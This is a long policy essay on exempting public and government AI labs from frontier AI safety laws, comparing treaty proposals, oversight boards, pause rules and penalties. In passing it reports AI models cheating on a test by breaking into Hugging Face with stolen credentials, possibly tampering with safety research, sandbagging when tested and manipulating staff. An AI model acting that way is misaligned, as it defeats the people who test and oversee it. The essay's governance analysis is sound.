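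Government networks aren't necessarily safer than companies' networks. US officials suspect that hackers tied to China used an AI tool called Artex to break into several agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). China routinely denies such accusations. The breach doesn't prove that a public AI lab would be easy to steal from, and a nuclear weapons laboratory's classified network may be more secure than anything a company has. But security varies widely among public bodies, and a university consortium is unlikely to be among the most secure.

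The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025. This is mildly reassuring, although a competent spy would keep a theft secret and the victim might never notice. The report also notes that a thief, unlike the developer, has no reputation or customers to lose. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a thief could share the model without its safeguards.

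### When a public lab's limits hold

Keeping a model in-house is the most valuable precaution available because it prevents harm from release. In the invented example, this leaves three other risks of 1% each, so the total risk falls to 3.0%.

It also helps prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Outsiders can't easily distil a model they can't query, so a public lab with no customers has an advantage here over a company that has to sell access.

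A model used only in-house can still do harm. While Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from general release, its staff used the model heavily for coding and producing data. Anthropic therefore considered whether the model might tamper with the company's systems, for example by altering the results of safety research. A public lab that used an AI assistant would face the same risk.

The harm may also spread beyond the lab. OpenAI found that its models broke into Hugging Face to look for secret information that would let them cheat on their test, and that in one instance they combined stolen login details with previously unknown software flaws. A lab that completely cut its model off from other networks would avoid most of this danger, but its scientists could no longer use the model to access online databases and journals, and they would probably ask for an exception before long.

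Restricting who can use the model helps if the group is small. Suppose each user has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing serious harm with it. With 500 users, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 0.5%. With 10,000 users, it's about 9.5%. A single project at a national laboratory might have 500 users, but an assistant for the staff of all 17 laboratories would have far more than 10,000.

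Companies restrict access too. Anthropic at first offered Mythos Preview only to a handpicked group of technology and security companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports more than 40 participants. This group was much smaller than the general public, but every organisation in it brought its own insiders and security weaknesses.

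Training on narrow data works best when the lab starts from scratch, as weather forecasters do, but even then the model isn't always safe. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, described altering software that designs drugs. The software had a medical purpose and could do little except design molecules. It normally penalised toxic molecules, but the scientists made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX.

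### How a research model finds other uses

A public lab may intend to use its model only for research and still lose control of it. Many public funders expect scientists to publish their results, and some labs, like the Swiss team, build models in order to publish them. Once a model is published, its developer has much less power to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards, as The Indian Express explained in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

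A lab may try to share its model only with other researchers. Meta tried this in February 2023 with LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave to approved applicants for non-commercial research. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. A public lab that shared weights with dozens of universities would rely on all of them to keep the files safe.

Public research can also move into a company. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, grew out of work at LMU Munich, a public university. The researchers developed it with the company Runway, using computing power from another company, Stability AI. After its release in August 2022, users soon learned to switch off its filter for sexual images. Several of the researchers went to work for Stability AI and in 2024 helped found another company, Black Forest Labs. None of this was improper, but an exemption for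 academic research would have covered the early work, and the work's academic origin might not have helped anyone predict what followed.

Other developers may build on a model without asking its makers. Cursor, which makes programming tools, used one of Moonshot's Kimi models to help build its own coding agent, according to Fortune (2026). Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for a different model. That model needn't contain any of Kimi's weights, so a rule that applied only to models containing those weights would not cover it.

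The lab itself may also change the model. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, and NIST and AISI tested it on a simulated attack on a company's network. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. In October Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which had much more training and solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 on Moonshot's hacking test. A regulator who had classified the model in July would have needed to classify it again.

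It's hard to say how large a change should trigger a new review. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's general-purpose model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. That threshold suits a very large retraining, but the training that made GPT-4o recommend enslaving humanity used only a tiny fraction of that amount.

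### Where to draw the line

A legislature that wanted to exempt only narrow systems would need a test for telling them apart from general-purpose models. Several tests are possible, but all have problems.

| What the test looks at | Why it's attractive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's stated purpose | Cheap to apply | Says little about what the model can do |
| Computation used in training | Easy to measure and hard to argue with | Catches large narrow models and misses small capable ones |
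| Training data | The lab can control it | Skills and bad behaviour can spread beyond the data |
| Inputs and outputs | Rules out many uses altogether | A restricted product may have a general-purpose model inside it |
| Performance on tests for dangerous abilities | Closest to the actual risk | Can reveal an ability but can't prove that it's absent |

The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text or speech, or make images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't count, even above that threshold, because it can't do much else. This test seems a sensible place to start, but it works less well over time, as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computation. Distillation makes the problem worse because it can give a small model some of the abilities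 of a much larger one.

A test of inputs and outputs has to apply to the model without the software around it. A public health chatbot that refuses to discuss anything except vaccines looks narrow to its users, but a thief who copied the weights, or an employee with access to them, would have the general-purpose model underneath.

Tests for dangerous abilities avoid these difficulties by measuring the danger directly. But they take time and skill, and they only find what the testers look for. NIST described some of its and AISI's work on Kimi K3 as preliminary. TechInformed reported that the agencies concluded the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. That finding is useful, but it only covers hacking, and a model that did badly on the same test could still be good at chemistry.

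The most workable rule is probably to count a model as narrow only if the lab trained it from scratch for one kind of task and its inputs and outputs don't allow any other kind. Everything else would count as general-purpose, including a company's model that a public lab had adapted for science. The weather model would qualify as narrow, but the health ministry's model wouldn't. The software that proposed VX might also qualify, so a legislature would still have to exclude systems that can design toxic chemicals or dangerous organisms.

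## Should a ban on the most advanced AI spare one public lab?

Some researchers want governments to ban the most advanced general-purpose models because they think nobody can yet build them safely for any purpose. Several of these researchers would exempt one public lab that governments jointly own. This would give the lab a monopoly on building such models, which goes further than giving it lighter duties than companies.

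### The Multinational AGI Consortium

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a treaty that would let only one lab in the world develop advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match or outdo people at most mental work.) Member countries would stop everyone else from training a model with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in New York's and California's laws. Apertus, the Swiss public model, used almost seven times that much, and Empire AI's Beta could reach the limit in under four weeks. The plan would therefore tightly restrict every public lab except one.

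Governments would enforce the ban partly through cloud-computing companies, which would have to refuse any training run above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this would need no new monitoring within each country, because cloud companies already track their customers' training runs. That may be true of a start-up that rents its chips, but a national laboratory often has its own computer, so the plan's controls on hardware matter more for public labs. Member countries would keep a register of AI chips and refuse to export chips, chip designs or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

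Researchers at MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, which was one of OpenAI's best at the time, and redesign them until they could prove them safe. They would build more capable models only after that, and slowly. The lab would have no internet connection, and its scientists would work in separate groups and promise not to do similar work after leaving. The paper suggests a neutral site such as Singapore. Members would share the benefits, starting with discoveries from narrow systems in fields such as medicine.

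Hausenloy and colleagues didn't propose voting rules or explain who could overrule the lab if it wrongly judged a model safe. They mentioned that an international auditor could complement MAGIC but didn't include one in their plan, and without an auditor the lab would regulate itself on behalf of the whole world.

Miotti developed the idea with other colleagues. *Taking control* (2023) argues that a global cap on computing would let MAGIC do its research without getting drawn into a race. *A Narrow Path* (2024) sets out three phases. First, countries would pass laws to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than people) for 20 years. Next, they would create international institutions, including a joint research lab called GUARD, to keep the ban from collapsing. Finally, scientists would work out how to build powerful AI that people can control. The 20-year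 ban appears to cover GUARD too, so the lab would be exempt only from lower limits.

One reader of *A Narrow Path* suggested letting GUARD sell shares and subscriptions to make the plan more acceptable to industry. This would give the lab a profit motive, and one of the main reasons to trust a public lab is that it doesn't have one.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, also limits what a joint lab could build. Under its suggested tiers, developers of higher-risk AI would need a licence, and only an international lab could build very high-risk AI. Nobody could build AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until there were sufficient safety measures. This structure is sensible, but it depends on telling "very high" from "extreme" risk before training a model, which nobody can reliably do yet.

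### A ban that covers governments too

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) exempts no lab. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. Each country would promise to obey the limits itself and enforce them on companies, so a lab would not be exempt just because the government runs it.

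| Limit | What it applies to | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 | Any larger group of AI chips | The owner must keep it in a declared, monitored facility |
| 10^22 operations | Training runs | Above this, a run needs advance approval from US and Chinese inspectors and may use only methods on an approved list |
| 10^23 operations | Further training of a finished model | Banned above this |
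| 10^24 operations | Training a new model | Banned above this |

The third limit would close a gap in New York's law, which lets a lab adapt a company's frontier model without counting as a frontier developer.

The draft allows exemptions for particular purposes. A technical body could permit runs above 10^24 operations for activities it considered safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles or safety evaluations. It would supervise them, and the United States and China could each veto its decisions. A national or joint lab could ask for this permission, but would have no general right to build more capable general-purpose models.

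Scher and colleagues reject a joint project as the immediate answer because they believe nobody, including an international body, knows how to make superintelligence safe. They mention a globally monitored project only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions.

Their treaty would also restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on spreading training across unmonitored sites and on more efficient AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue if it didn't advance general abilities. The research restrictions might be more intrusive for a university than the computing limits, because they would forbid publishing or teaching prohibited research as well as doing it.

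The reason for restricting research is that better methods gradually make any computing limit less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. A model that takes 10^24 operations today would then take

10^24 / 3^*n*

operations after *n* years. That falls to 10^22, the point where monitoring starts, after about 4.2 years. At the rate used earlier, 16 chips could do the training in 18 days. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted MAGIC to lower its limit as methods improved, but that would eventually mean policing quite ordinary computers.

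Checking on governments would be harder than checking on companies. The draft treaty allows more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. Countries could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve it unanimously. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own lab.

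Refusing an inspection would arouse suspicion, and both countries would keep spying on each other. The treaty would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Even so, the inspection rule is weakest for the two governments most able to run a secret project.

Countries would first respond to violations with measures such as sanctions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that if these failed, countries could carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. Attacking another government's lab could easily start a war, which makes the weakness in the inspection rule more serious.

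### A national project to win a race

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to reach AGI before China. Under the proposal, the government would give leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term contracts rather than ban them from competing.

The commission's programme wouldn't be a monopoly, and the commission didn't recommend exempting it from safety rules. But the commission wanted public money to speed up AI development, whereas MAGIC would have a monopoly so that it could work slowly. A government that set up a lab to win a race would have a strong reason to exempt it from any rule that slowed it down.

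### Would one lab be safer than several?

If five labs are trying to build a dangerous technology, there are five chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%.

With one lab the chance is 2%, or less if the lab is more careful because it has no competitors. But the labs' risks probably aren't independent. If every lab uses the same flawed training method, they may all fail for the same reason, and closing four of them would help much less.

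*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines a less ambitious plan, in which Western countries merge their projects and China keeps its own. Forethought expected this to reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Regulation can also slow companies down, and competition sometimes improves safety by encouraging them to publish safety research and scrutinise each other's systems.

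The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Combining Western computing power might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause when its models became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects. And if the US government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it might find pausing politically difficult even with a long lead.

Forethought was also unsure whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would also be a more attractive target, and a government could instead provide strong security for several projects. MAGIC would need scientists from many countries, including rivals, and Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged that admitting more of them could make the lab less secure.

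A single lab could also fail at safety research by choosing the wrong approach. Hausenloy and colleagues thought a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress, and suggested a network of fewer than ten labs instead. Each lab would set its own scientific direction, but several labs would be harder to secure and control than one.

Some readers of Forethought's paper replied that it had overlooked the main benefit of merging projects, which is much slower progress. The paper had mentioned bureaucracy and reduced innovation, but mainly as reasons the United States might not extend its lead. People who worry more about losing control of AI than about losing to China would see a slower project as a good thing.

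This disagreement depends largely on how likely AI is to escape human control. The Forethought researchers put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which is lower than many others' estimates. They acknowledged that their conclusion could be wrong if that danger is greater than the danger from concentrated power.

Another critic of MAGIC argued that if the computing limit is low enough that exceeding it is clearly safe, governments will want to exceed it for their own projects, and that if exceeding it might be dangerous, the danger applies to MAGIC too. This is a good objection to exempting a lab merely because it's international. It's less persuasive against a lab that moves slowly, because nobody knows exactly where the danger starts, and one lab taking small steps is less likely to go past that point than several in a hurry. But this reasoning justifies exempting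 a lab only if it's cautious, which a public lab may not be.

The best argument for an exempt lab is that someone has to learn how to make advanced AI safe. A complete ban wouldn't stop this work, because researchers could still study existing models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, many with publicly available weights. That gives safety researchers plenty to work on, though some problems may appear only in more capable models.

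### Who would control the lab?

Forethought tentatively concluded that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate too much power. No competitor would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose misconduct, and the project would be closely tied to the US government. That would also make it easier for a small group to use the project to seize power.

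A government could require the project to share its models with companies that would sell access to them, and could restrict the project's political lobbying. But Forethought pointed out that a monopoly may abandon its own rules without suffering at all, whereas a company that ignores its competitors may go out of business.

Sharing control between countries would reduce this danger. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes putting most frontier computing power in a few secure facilities under an international body. Member states could halt dangerous work together through shared off-switches or, in extreme cases, alone. However, one country might also threaten to stop the work to win an unrelated dispute.

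Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines whether governments should develop AGI together. One of its notes tentatively concludes that an international project is both feasible and desirable, so someone who opposes a Western monopoly could still support a shared lab.

Governments would still have to trust each other enough to create a joint lab. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. America would have given up its atomic bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first, and the plan failed. A country that leads in AI would have similar reasons to delay handing its models to the lab, and its rivals would have reason to object.

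Recent reactions to much milder proposals aren't encouraging. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged companies and governments to slow AI development and cooperate internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

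A monopoly would simplify one part of verification, because any large training run outside the lab would be illegal. But members would also need to know that the lab was following the agreed plan and that its scientists weren't taking new methods back to their home countries. MAGIC would rely partly on secrecy agreements and bans on similar work elsewhere. These might restrain an individual scientist but would be little use if a government ordered its scientists to share what they had learned.

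### Limits proposed in late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a second essay, with principles for a law on frontier AI. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to assess a new model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, as well as at release. Regulators could block any of these steps if the risk was unacceptable.

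Amodei also proposed that companies initially wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. He preferred limits on capability to limits on computing, and wanted a qualified agency, such as the American testing centre CAISSI, to set the thresholds. These rules would suit a public lab that never released its models, because several apply before release. But Amodei's law would not cover a lab that government staff ran themselves.

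In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Labs would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman also wanted every frontier lab to commit to never building superintelligence in a way that gives up human control. A government lab could make the same commitment, but they did not propose requiring it to.

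They suggested measuring progress mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. A secret government lab's score would be at least as hard to check.

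The Institute for Progress has proposed limits that would take effect only if companies automated much of their AI research and this created serious risks. Once a company passed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to shift computing power and staff to spreading existing AI or making automated research safer. Financial incentives might have little effect on a government-run lab, but the government could order it to make the same shift.

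If governments limited only companies, they could create an exempt public lab without meaning to. Suppose a law barred companies from training models above a certain capability, and a defence ministry kept training more capable ones with its own staff and chips. The ministry would soon have the most capable models in the country, and perhaps a monopoly like MAGIC's, but without MAGIC's duty to prove its models safe or share their benefits with other countries.

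An agreement between governments could avoid this problem. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could in principle cover the governments most likely to build frontier models themselves. But members would have to agree to disclose incidents at their own labs and let outsiders check those labs, and they could easily settle on a text that applies these duties only to companies.

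## What conditions could an exemption carry?

A legislature that exempts a public lab can lift one duty, such as publication, or all of them. New York exempted Empire AI from all of them with the words "nothing in this article shall apply". That wording also covers future duties, so if the legislature later required frontier developers to report near misses, Empire AI would be exempt from that too. If an exemption instead lists the duties it lifts, any new duty applies to the lab automatically.

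Some labs need a narrower exemption than they might think, because New York already lets developers redact sensitive passages. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

A broader exemption might be acceptable if it came with conditions.

### A limit on capability

A capability limit ends the exemption when a lab's models become dangerous enough. It could set one threshold for computing power and another for test results, and exceeding either would end the exemption.

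The computing limit can apply before training starts, because the lab knows how large a run it is planning. The lab can't run tests until it has a model.

Tests can miss abilities that nobody looked for, and a model may deliberately do badly if it recognises that it is being tested. A lab that would lose its exemption by finding a dangerous ability also has a reason not to look very hard, so an outsider should run the tests or check them.

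*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compares how often companies' safety frameworks called for new tests. The frameworks set thresholds based on increases in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as extra operations. OpenAI's called for new tests after a twofold increase, Anthropic's after a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold increase. Over a tenfold increase, OpenAI's rule would require three rounds of tests and Google DeepMind's would require one.

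### Rules at least as strict as the law

An exemption could require a lab to follow substitute rules that protect people at least as well as the general law. The UK Ministry of Defence has made a similar promise. Where safety law doesn't apply to the ministry's work, *JSP 815 Element 3* (2026) requires its own arrangements to produce results that are "so far as is reasonably practicable, at least as good as" the law's.

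Britain's main workplace safety law also limits every employer's general duty to what is "reasonably practicable", so the phrase is less of a loophole than it looks. It weakens the promise more when the civilian rule is fixed, such as a vehicle weight limit. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Annex B* (2026) describes a committee that examines each request to exempt operational military vehicles from such rules.

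If a law doesn't apply to the UK Ministry of Defence and the ministry has no policy of its own, staff must follow the law's intent as if it did apply. A similar default for an AI lab would give it rules to follow even before it finished writing its own. The ministry also extends its safety commitments to suppliers. Under its *SMP10. Safety Requirements and Contracts*, projects should be at least as safe as the law would require, and contractors should let the ministry's safety authorities audit them.

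It's hard to tell whether the ministry keeps its promise. Its internal regulator, the Defence Safety Authority, rates its confidence in each defence organisation's safety management. For the year to March 2026, the *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026) rated five of eight organisations "limited" for safety and the other three "moderate", with none receiving the top rating, "substantial". The authority found that most failures came from people not applying existing policies, so an exempt AI lab could copy the law word for word into its own policies and still be less safe than one bound by it. But the report doesn't compare the ministry with civilian employers, which might do no better.

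American agencies need the labor secretary's approval before they can replace a workplace safety standard. The Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 12196* (1980) requires each agency head to run a safety programme and follow the standards that apply to private employers. An agency that wants a different standard must explain to the secretary how it will give "equivalent or greater protection".

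The labor secretary has less power once a programme is running. After an inspection, the secretary can report violations and recommend corrections, but unresolved disagreements go to the president. This arrangement would work badly for an AI lab whose deadline the president had set. The order also does not cover military personnel or uniquely military equipment, systems and operations.

California's SB 53, like New York's act, lets developers follow substitute rules for only one duty, incident reporting. Under AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to or stricter than SB 53's and it is intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that chooses to follow the designated document but breaks its requirements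 also violates SB 53, even if the document is only guidance.

Unlike New York, California doesn't require developers to send it a copy of each federal report, so the state might never learn of an accident that a developer had properly reported to the federal government.

A good condition for a public lab would combine these models by requiring the lab to prove to an outsider that its rules were as strict as the law. The lab would lose the approval if its rules stopped meeting that standard. Rules can become less strict after approval, as the Department of Energy's recent cuts to its nuclear safety orders showed.

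### An overseer who can stop the work

Rules are of little use if a lab's managers can waive them to meet a deadline. To reduce this danger, Hastings-Woodhouse proposed seven safety features for the US government to adopt if it took over the country's AGI development and ran it as a single project. She didn't take a position on whether it should do so.

| Feature | What it involves | What remains unproven |
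|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels | Staff report to leaders at regular intervals, after large increases in computing and whenever a dangerous ability appears | Nobody has a complete list of dangerous abilities or reliable tests for them |
| Pause rules | Technical staff can halt training, and work stops at checkpoints until the team shows that it's safe to continue | Nobody can yet make a complete safety case for much more capable models |
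| A board | Technical experts approve or block training and internal use | Experts disagree about the risks, and about who counts as an expert |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks safety practices and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Forecasts of AI catastrophe vary enormously |
| A geopolitics division | Analysts track rivals and plan for crises such as stolen weights or an attempted coup | Estimates of rivals' progress have been wrong before |
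| A verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with AI treaties | Controls built into chips may take years to develop |
| A plan for automated research | The board limits how much authority AI has over research and how far it can speed it up | People may not be able to review the work fast enough |

Hastings-Woodhouse suggested that the president nominate the board's members and the Senate confirm them, much as they do for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Unlike the nuclear board, the AI board would need binding power from Congress over training at each new level of computing and over specific internal uses. The board would judge only technical safety, while other officials would decide how to use AI against rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledged that the two overlap, because fear of a rival could make a board member accept more risk.

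The project would need the board's approval before training began, after the main phase of training, before staff used the model, and before the model got new permissions. Each time, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The project could continue only if a supermajority agreed.

Suppose the board has five members and each has an independent 30% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. A simple majority would approve it about 16% of the time, but a rule requiring four votes would cut that to 3%. If each member also had a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, the stricter rule would block it 47% of the time instead of 16%. In practice the members' mistakes wouldn't be independent, because they would all rely on the same tests.

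A president could weaken such a board by leaving seats empty, as has happened with the nuclear board. Those vacancies left the Department of Energy free to carry on, but a project that needed four votes to proceed would have to stop if the board had fewer than four members. The president would then have good reason to fill the seats, though perhaps with people who would always vote yes.

The pause rules would let even junior technical staff stop a training run by contacting one designated person. That person would avoid interacting with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever called the halt might have to justify it within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, with the board making the final decision. The president could also order a halt. Toyota has a similar rule that lets any worker on a production line stop the line.

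A saboteur could abuse this power. Hastings-Woodhouse considered letting staff request a pause rather than order one, but thought this might be too slow if a model could escape control within minutes. False alarms needn't cost much, since developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one. Stopping 10,000 chips for an hour would waste about $20,000 at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier.

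No government has tried the whole arrangement on an AI project. Hastings-Woodhouse concluded that following her rules would delay AGI until safety science improved, and that the project should accept the delay. A government that started the project to win a race might prefer to change the rules.

A state can give an overseer real power over the state's own staff. In the year to March 2026, Britain's military aviation regulator, part of the Defence Safety Authority, halted all crewed flying at one unit because of safety problems.

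### Securing and sharing the model

An exempt lab should still have to secure its model weights. New York and California only require large developers to describe their security practices and follow them. An exemption could set a minimum standard that rises with the model's abilities, and require outside experts to test the lab's security by trying to break in. Even a good standard might not keep out a foreign intelligence service.

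The exemption should also end before anyone outside the lab gets the model, so that a company can't use the lab to avoid the law. This condition should cover licences and online access as well as sales, unlike New York's 2025 transfer rule, and should make the recipient responsible for the model as if it had trained it. Outside testers with a plan to contain the model would need an exception.

Such a condition still wouldn't cover what researchers take to a new employer or what a company learns from the lab's published data.

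### Reporting accidents and raising concerns

A lab with secrets to keep can still report accidents confidentially. From January 2028, New York's regulator must produce a yearly report with anonymised information about serious AI incidents. If public labs had to report too, readers could compare them with companies. But with only one or two public labs in the state, readers might also guess which one had the accident.

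New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents starts when a developer decides that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe it has. A lab that doesn't monitor its models may never reach that point, so a reporting condition should require monitoring too.

A classified lab would have to report to a federal official with the right clearance. Governments can send such reports quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse described a system set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the White House. In its first year, it cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one.

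Inspectors also need help from people who see the work every day. For more than two years, a British government veterinary laboratory in Devon failed to properly kill tuberculosis bacteria in samples before sending them to another laboratory. Staff there handled the samples without adequate protection. Some employees raised concerns, but managers failed to act, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

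Employees who speak up need an answer as well as protection from punishment. Several American agencies have a dissent channel, which lets staff formally disagree with a decision. Some channels only pass the complaint to managers. Hastings-Woodhouse preferred the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version, in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the disagreement, and the employee can appeal the outcome. She also proposed letting a representative speak for the employee so the employee can stay anonymous, although in a small team the technical details might identify them.

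Existing legal protection for whistleblowers may not be enough. The law protects federal contractors' employees when they report a "substantial and specific danger", which is difficult to prove when experts disagree about AI's risks. Hastings-Woodhouse suggested protecting anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. A legislature could also copy the deadlines in Executive Order 12196, which requires agencies to inspect within 24 hours for an imminent danger, three working days for a potentially serious one and 20 working days for anything else.

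### An expiry date

An exemption could carry an expiry date, so that it ends unless the government renews it. In May 2003 the British government said it would seek to remove the Crown's immunity from workplace safety enforcement "when parliamentary time allows", according to Hansard's *HC Deb 08 May 2003 vol 404 c801W* (2003). The immunity had no end date, so the government could keep it by doing nothing, and it was still in place in September 2026.

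Legislators may renew an exemption every time without much thought, but that would be harder to justify if the overseer had to publish a report before each vote. Two years seems a reasonable term, since a leading lab could release about 15 models in that time at the pace of early 2026.

Emergencies need a much shorter exception, and Britain's doctrine of combat immunity is a useful example. It protects people from negligence claims over what they do in actual or imminent fighting, but not over earlier planning and preparation. The military can't declare the immunity in advance and has to argue for it afterwards. A similar rule for AI could excuse a commander who used an untested model while under attack, but not a lab that had skipped the tests months before.

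### How can a state punish itself?

New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If it fined a public lab, the legislature could replace the money in the next budget.

Britain relies on public embarrassment when a government body breaks workplace safety law. The Health and Safety Executive can't prosecute central government, even for ignoring a safety notice, according to its *Enforcement against Crown bodies*. It can instead issue a Crown censure, a formal record that there was enough evidence to prosecute an ordinary employer. The Ministry of Defence expects the senior leader responsible to attend the censure hearing in person.

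A censure carries no financial penalty. Mondaq's *What happens when the Crown breaches its health and safety duties* contrasts this with the case of Hampshire County Council, which has no immunity. A court fined the council £1.4 million in 2019 over safety failings that led to life-changing injuries to a small child.

HSE's register lists 46 Crown Censures since 1999, more than half of them against the Ministry of Defence or the armed forces. One was against HSE's own laboratory, where escaping hydrogen caught fire and burned a worker. HSM's *HSE issued with Crown Censure over worker injury* reports that HSE accepted the censure and admitted the breach, which is to its credit.

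Censures can take a long time. In August 2016 a bullet killed Private Conor McPherson during a night-time exercise at Heely Dod Range in Northumberland. HSE found that the army had planned the exercise poorly, but didn't censure the army until May 2024. In January 2026 another member of the armed forces died on the same range. An inquiry into that death is under way, and the two deaths may have different causes. Still, a censure issued nearly eight years after an accident can't do much to prevent the next one.

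Individual officials can be prosecuted, but HSE's *Proceeding against Crown employees (HSWA s7 36(2))* says HSE won't prosecute a civil servant as a substitute for the department. This policy protects junior staff from taking the blame for their superiors, but leaves the department without a criminal penalty.

American inspectors general can issue subpoenas and receive complaints from staff, but they can't order an agency to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse doubted that existing offices had enough technical expertise to assess AI, so she suggested a special inspector general for the project, like the one that monitored reconstruction in Afghanistan. That official would also need protection from dismissals like those of January 2025.

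A court can order a lab to file a report or stop a training run, and can hold officials in contempt if they refuse. New York's act provides only financial penalties and doesn't let private citizens sue. Letting courts issue such orders would help, although a legislature can change the law afterwards, as Congress did for the Tellico Dam.

New York could put safety conditions in its contract for Empire AI's research institute. From May 2027, the state's development corporation must publish a yearly report on the institute, according to Counsel Stack's *Empire AI consortium reports* (2026). The New York State Senate's text requires the report to assess compliance with the contract, so the public would learn each year whether Empire AI was meeting the conditions. The state may have most influence before it hands over money. It should check compliance before it pays for new chips, because a lab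 that already has them can keep training. But withholding money would hurt researchers who had done nothing wrong.

An order to stop work is probably the most useful penalty, because a legislature can't restore lost time the way it can reimburse a fine. At $2 per chip-hour, a week's halt on 10,000 chips would waste about $3.4 million of computing, slightly more than New York's largest fine for a single violation.

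### Matching the exemption to the reason

| Reason for an exemption | Narrowest exemption it supports |
|---|---|
| The lab has no profit motive | None |
| Compliance takes money from public research | Relief from fees and some paperwork, or a grant to cover the cost |
| Safety researchers need dangerous models | Permission to test particular models with safeguards off, under a containment plan |
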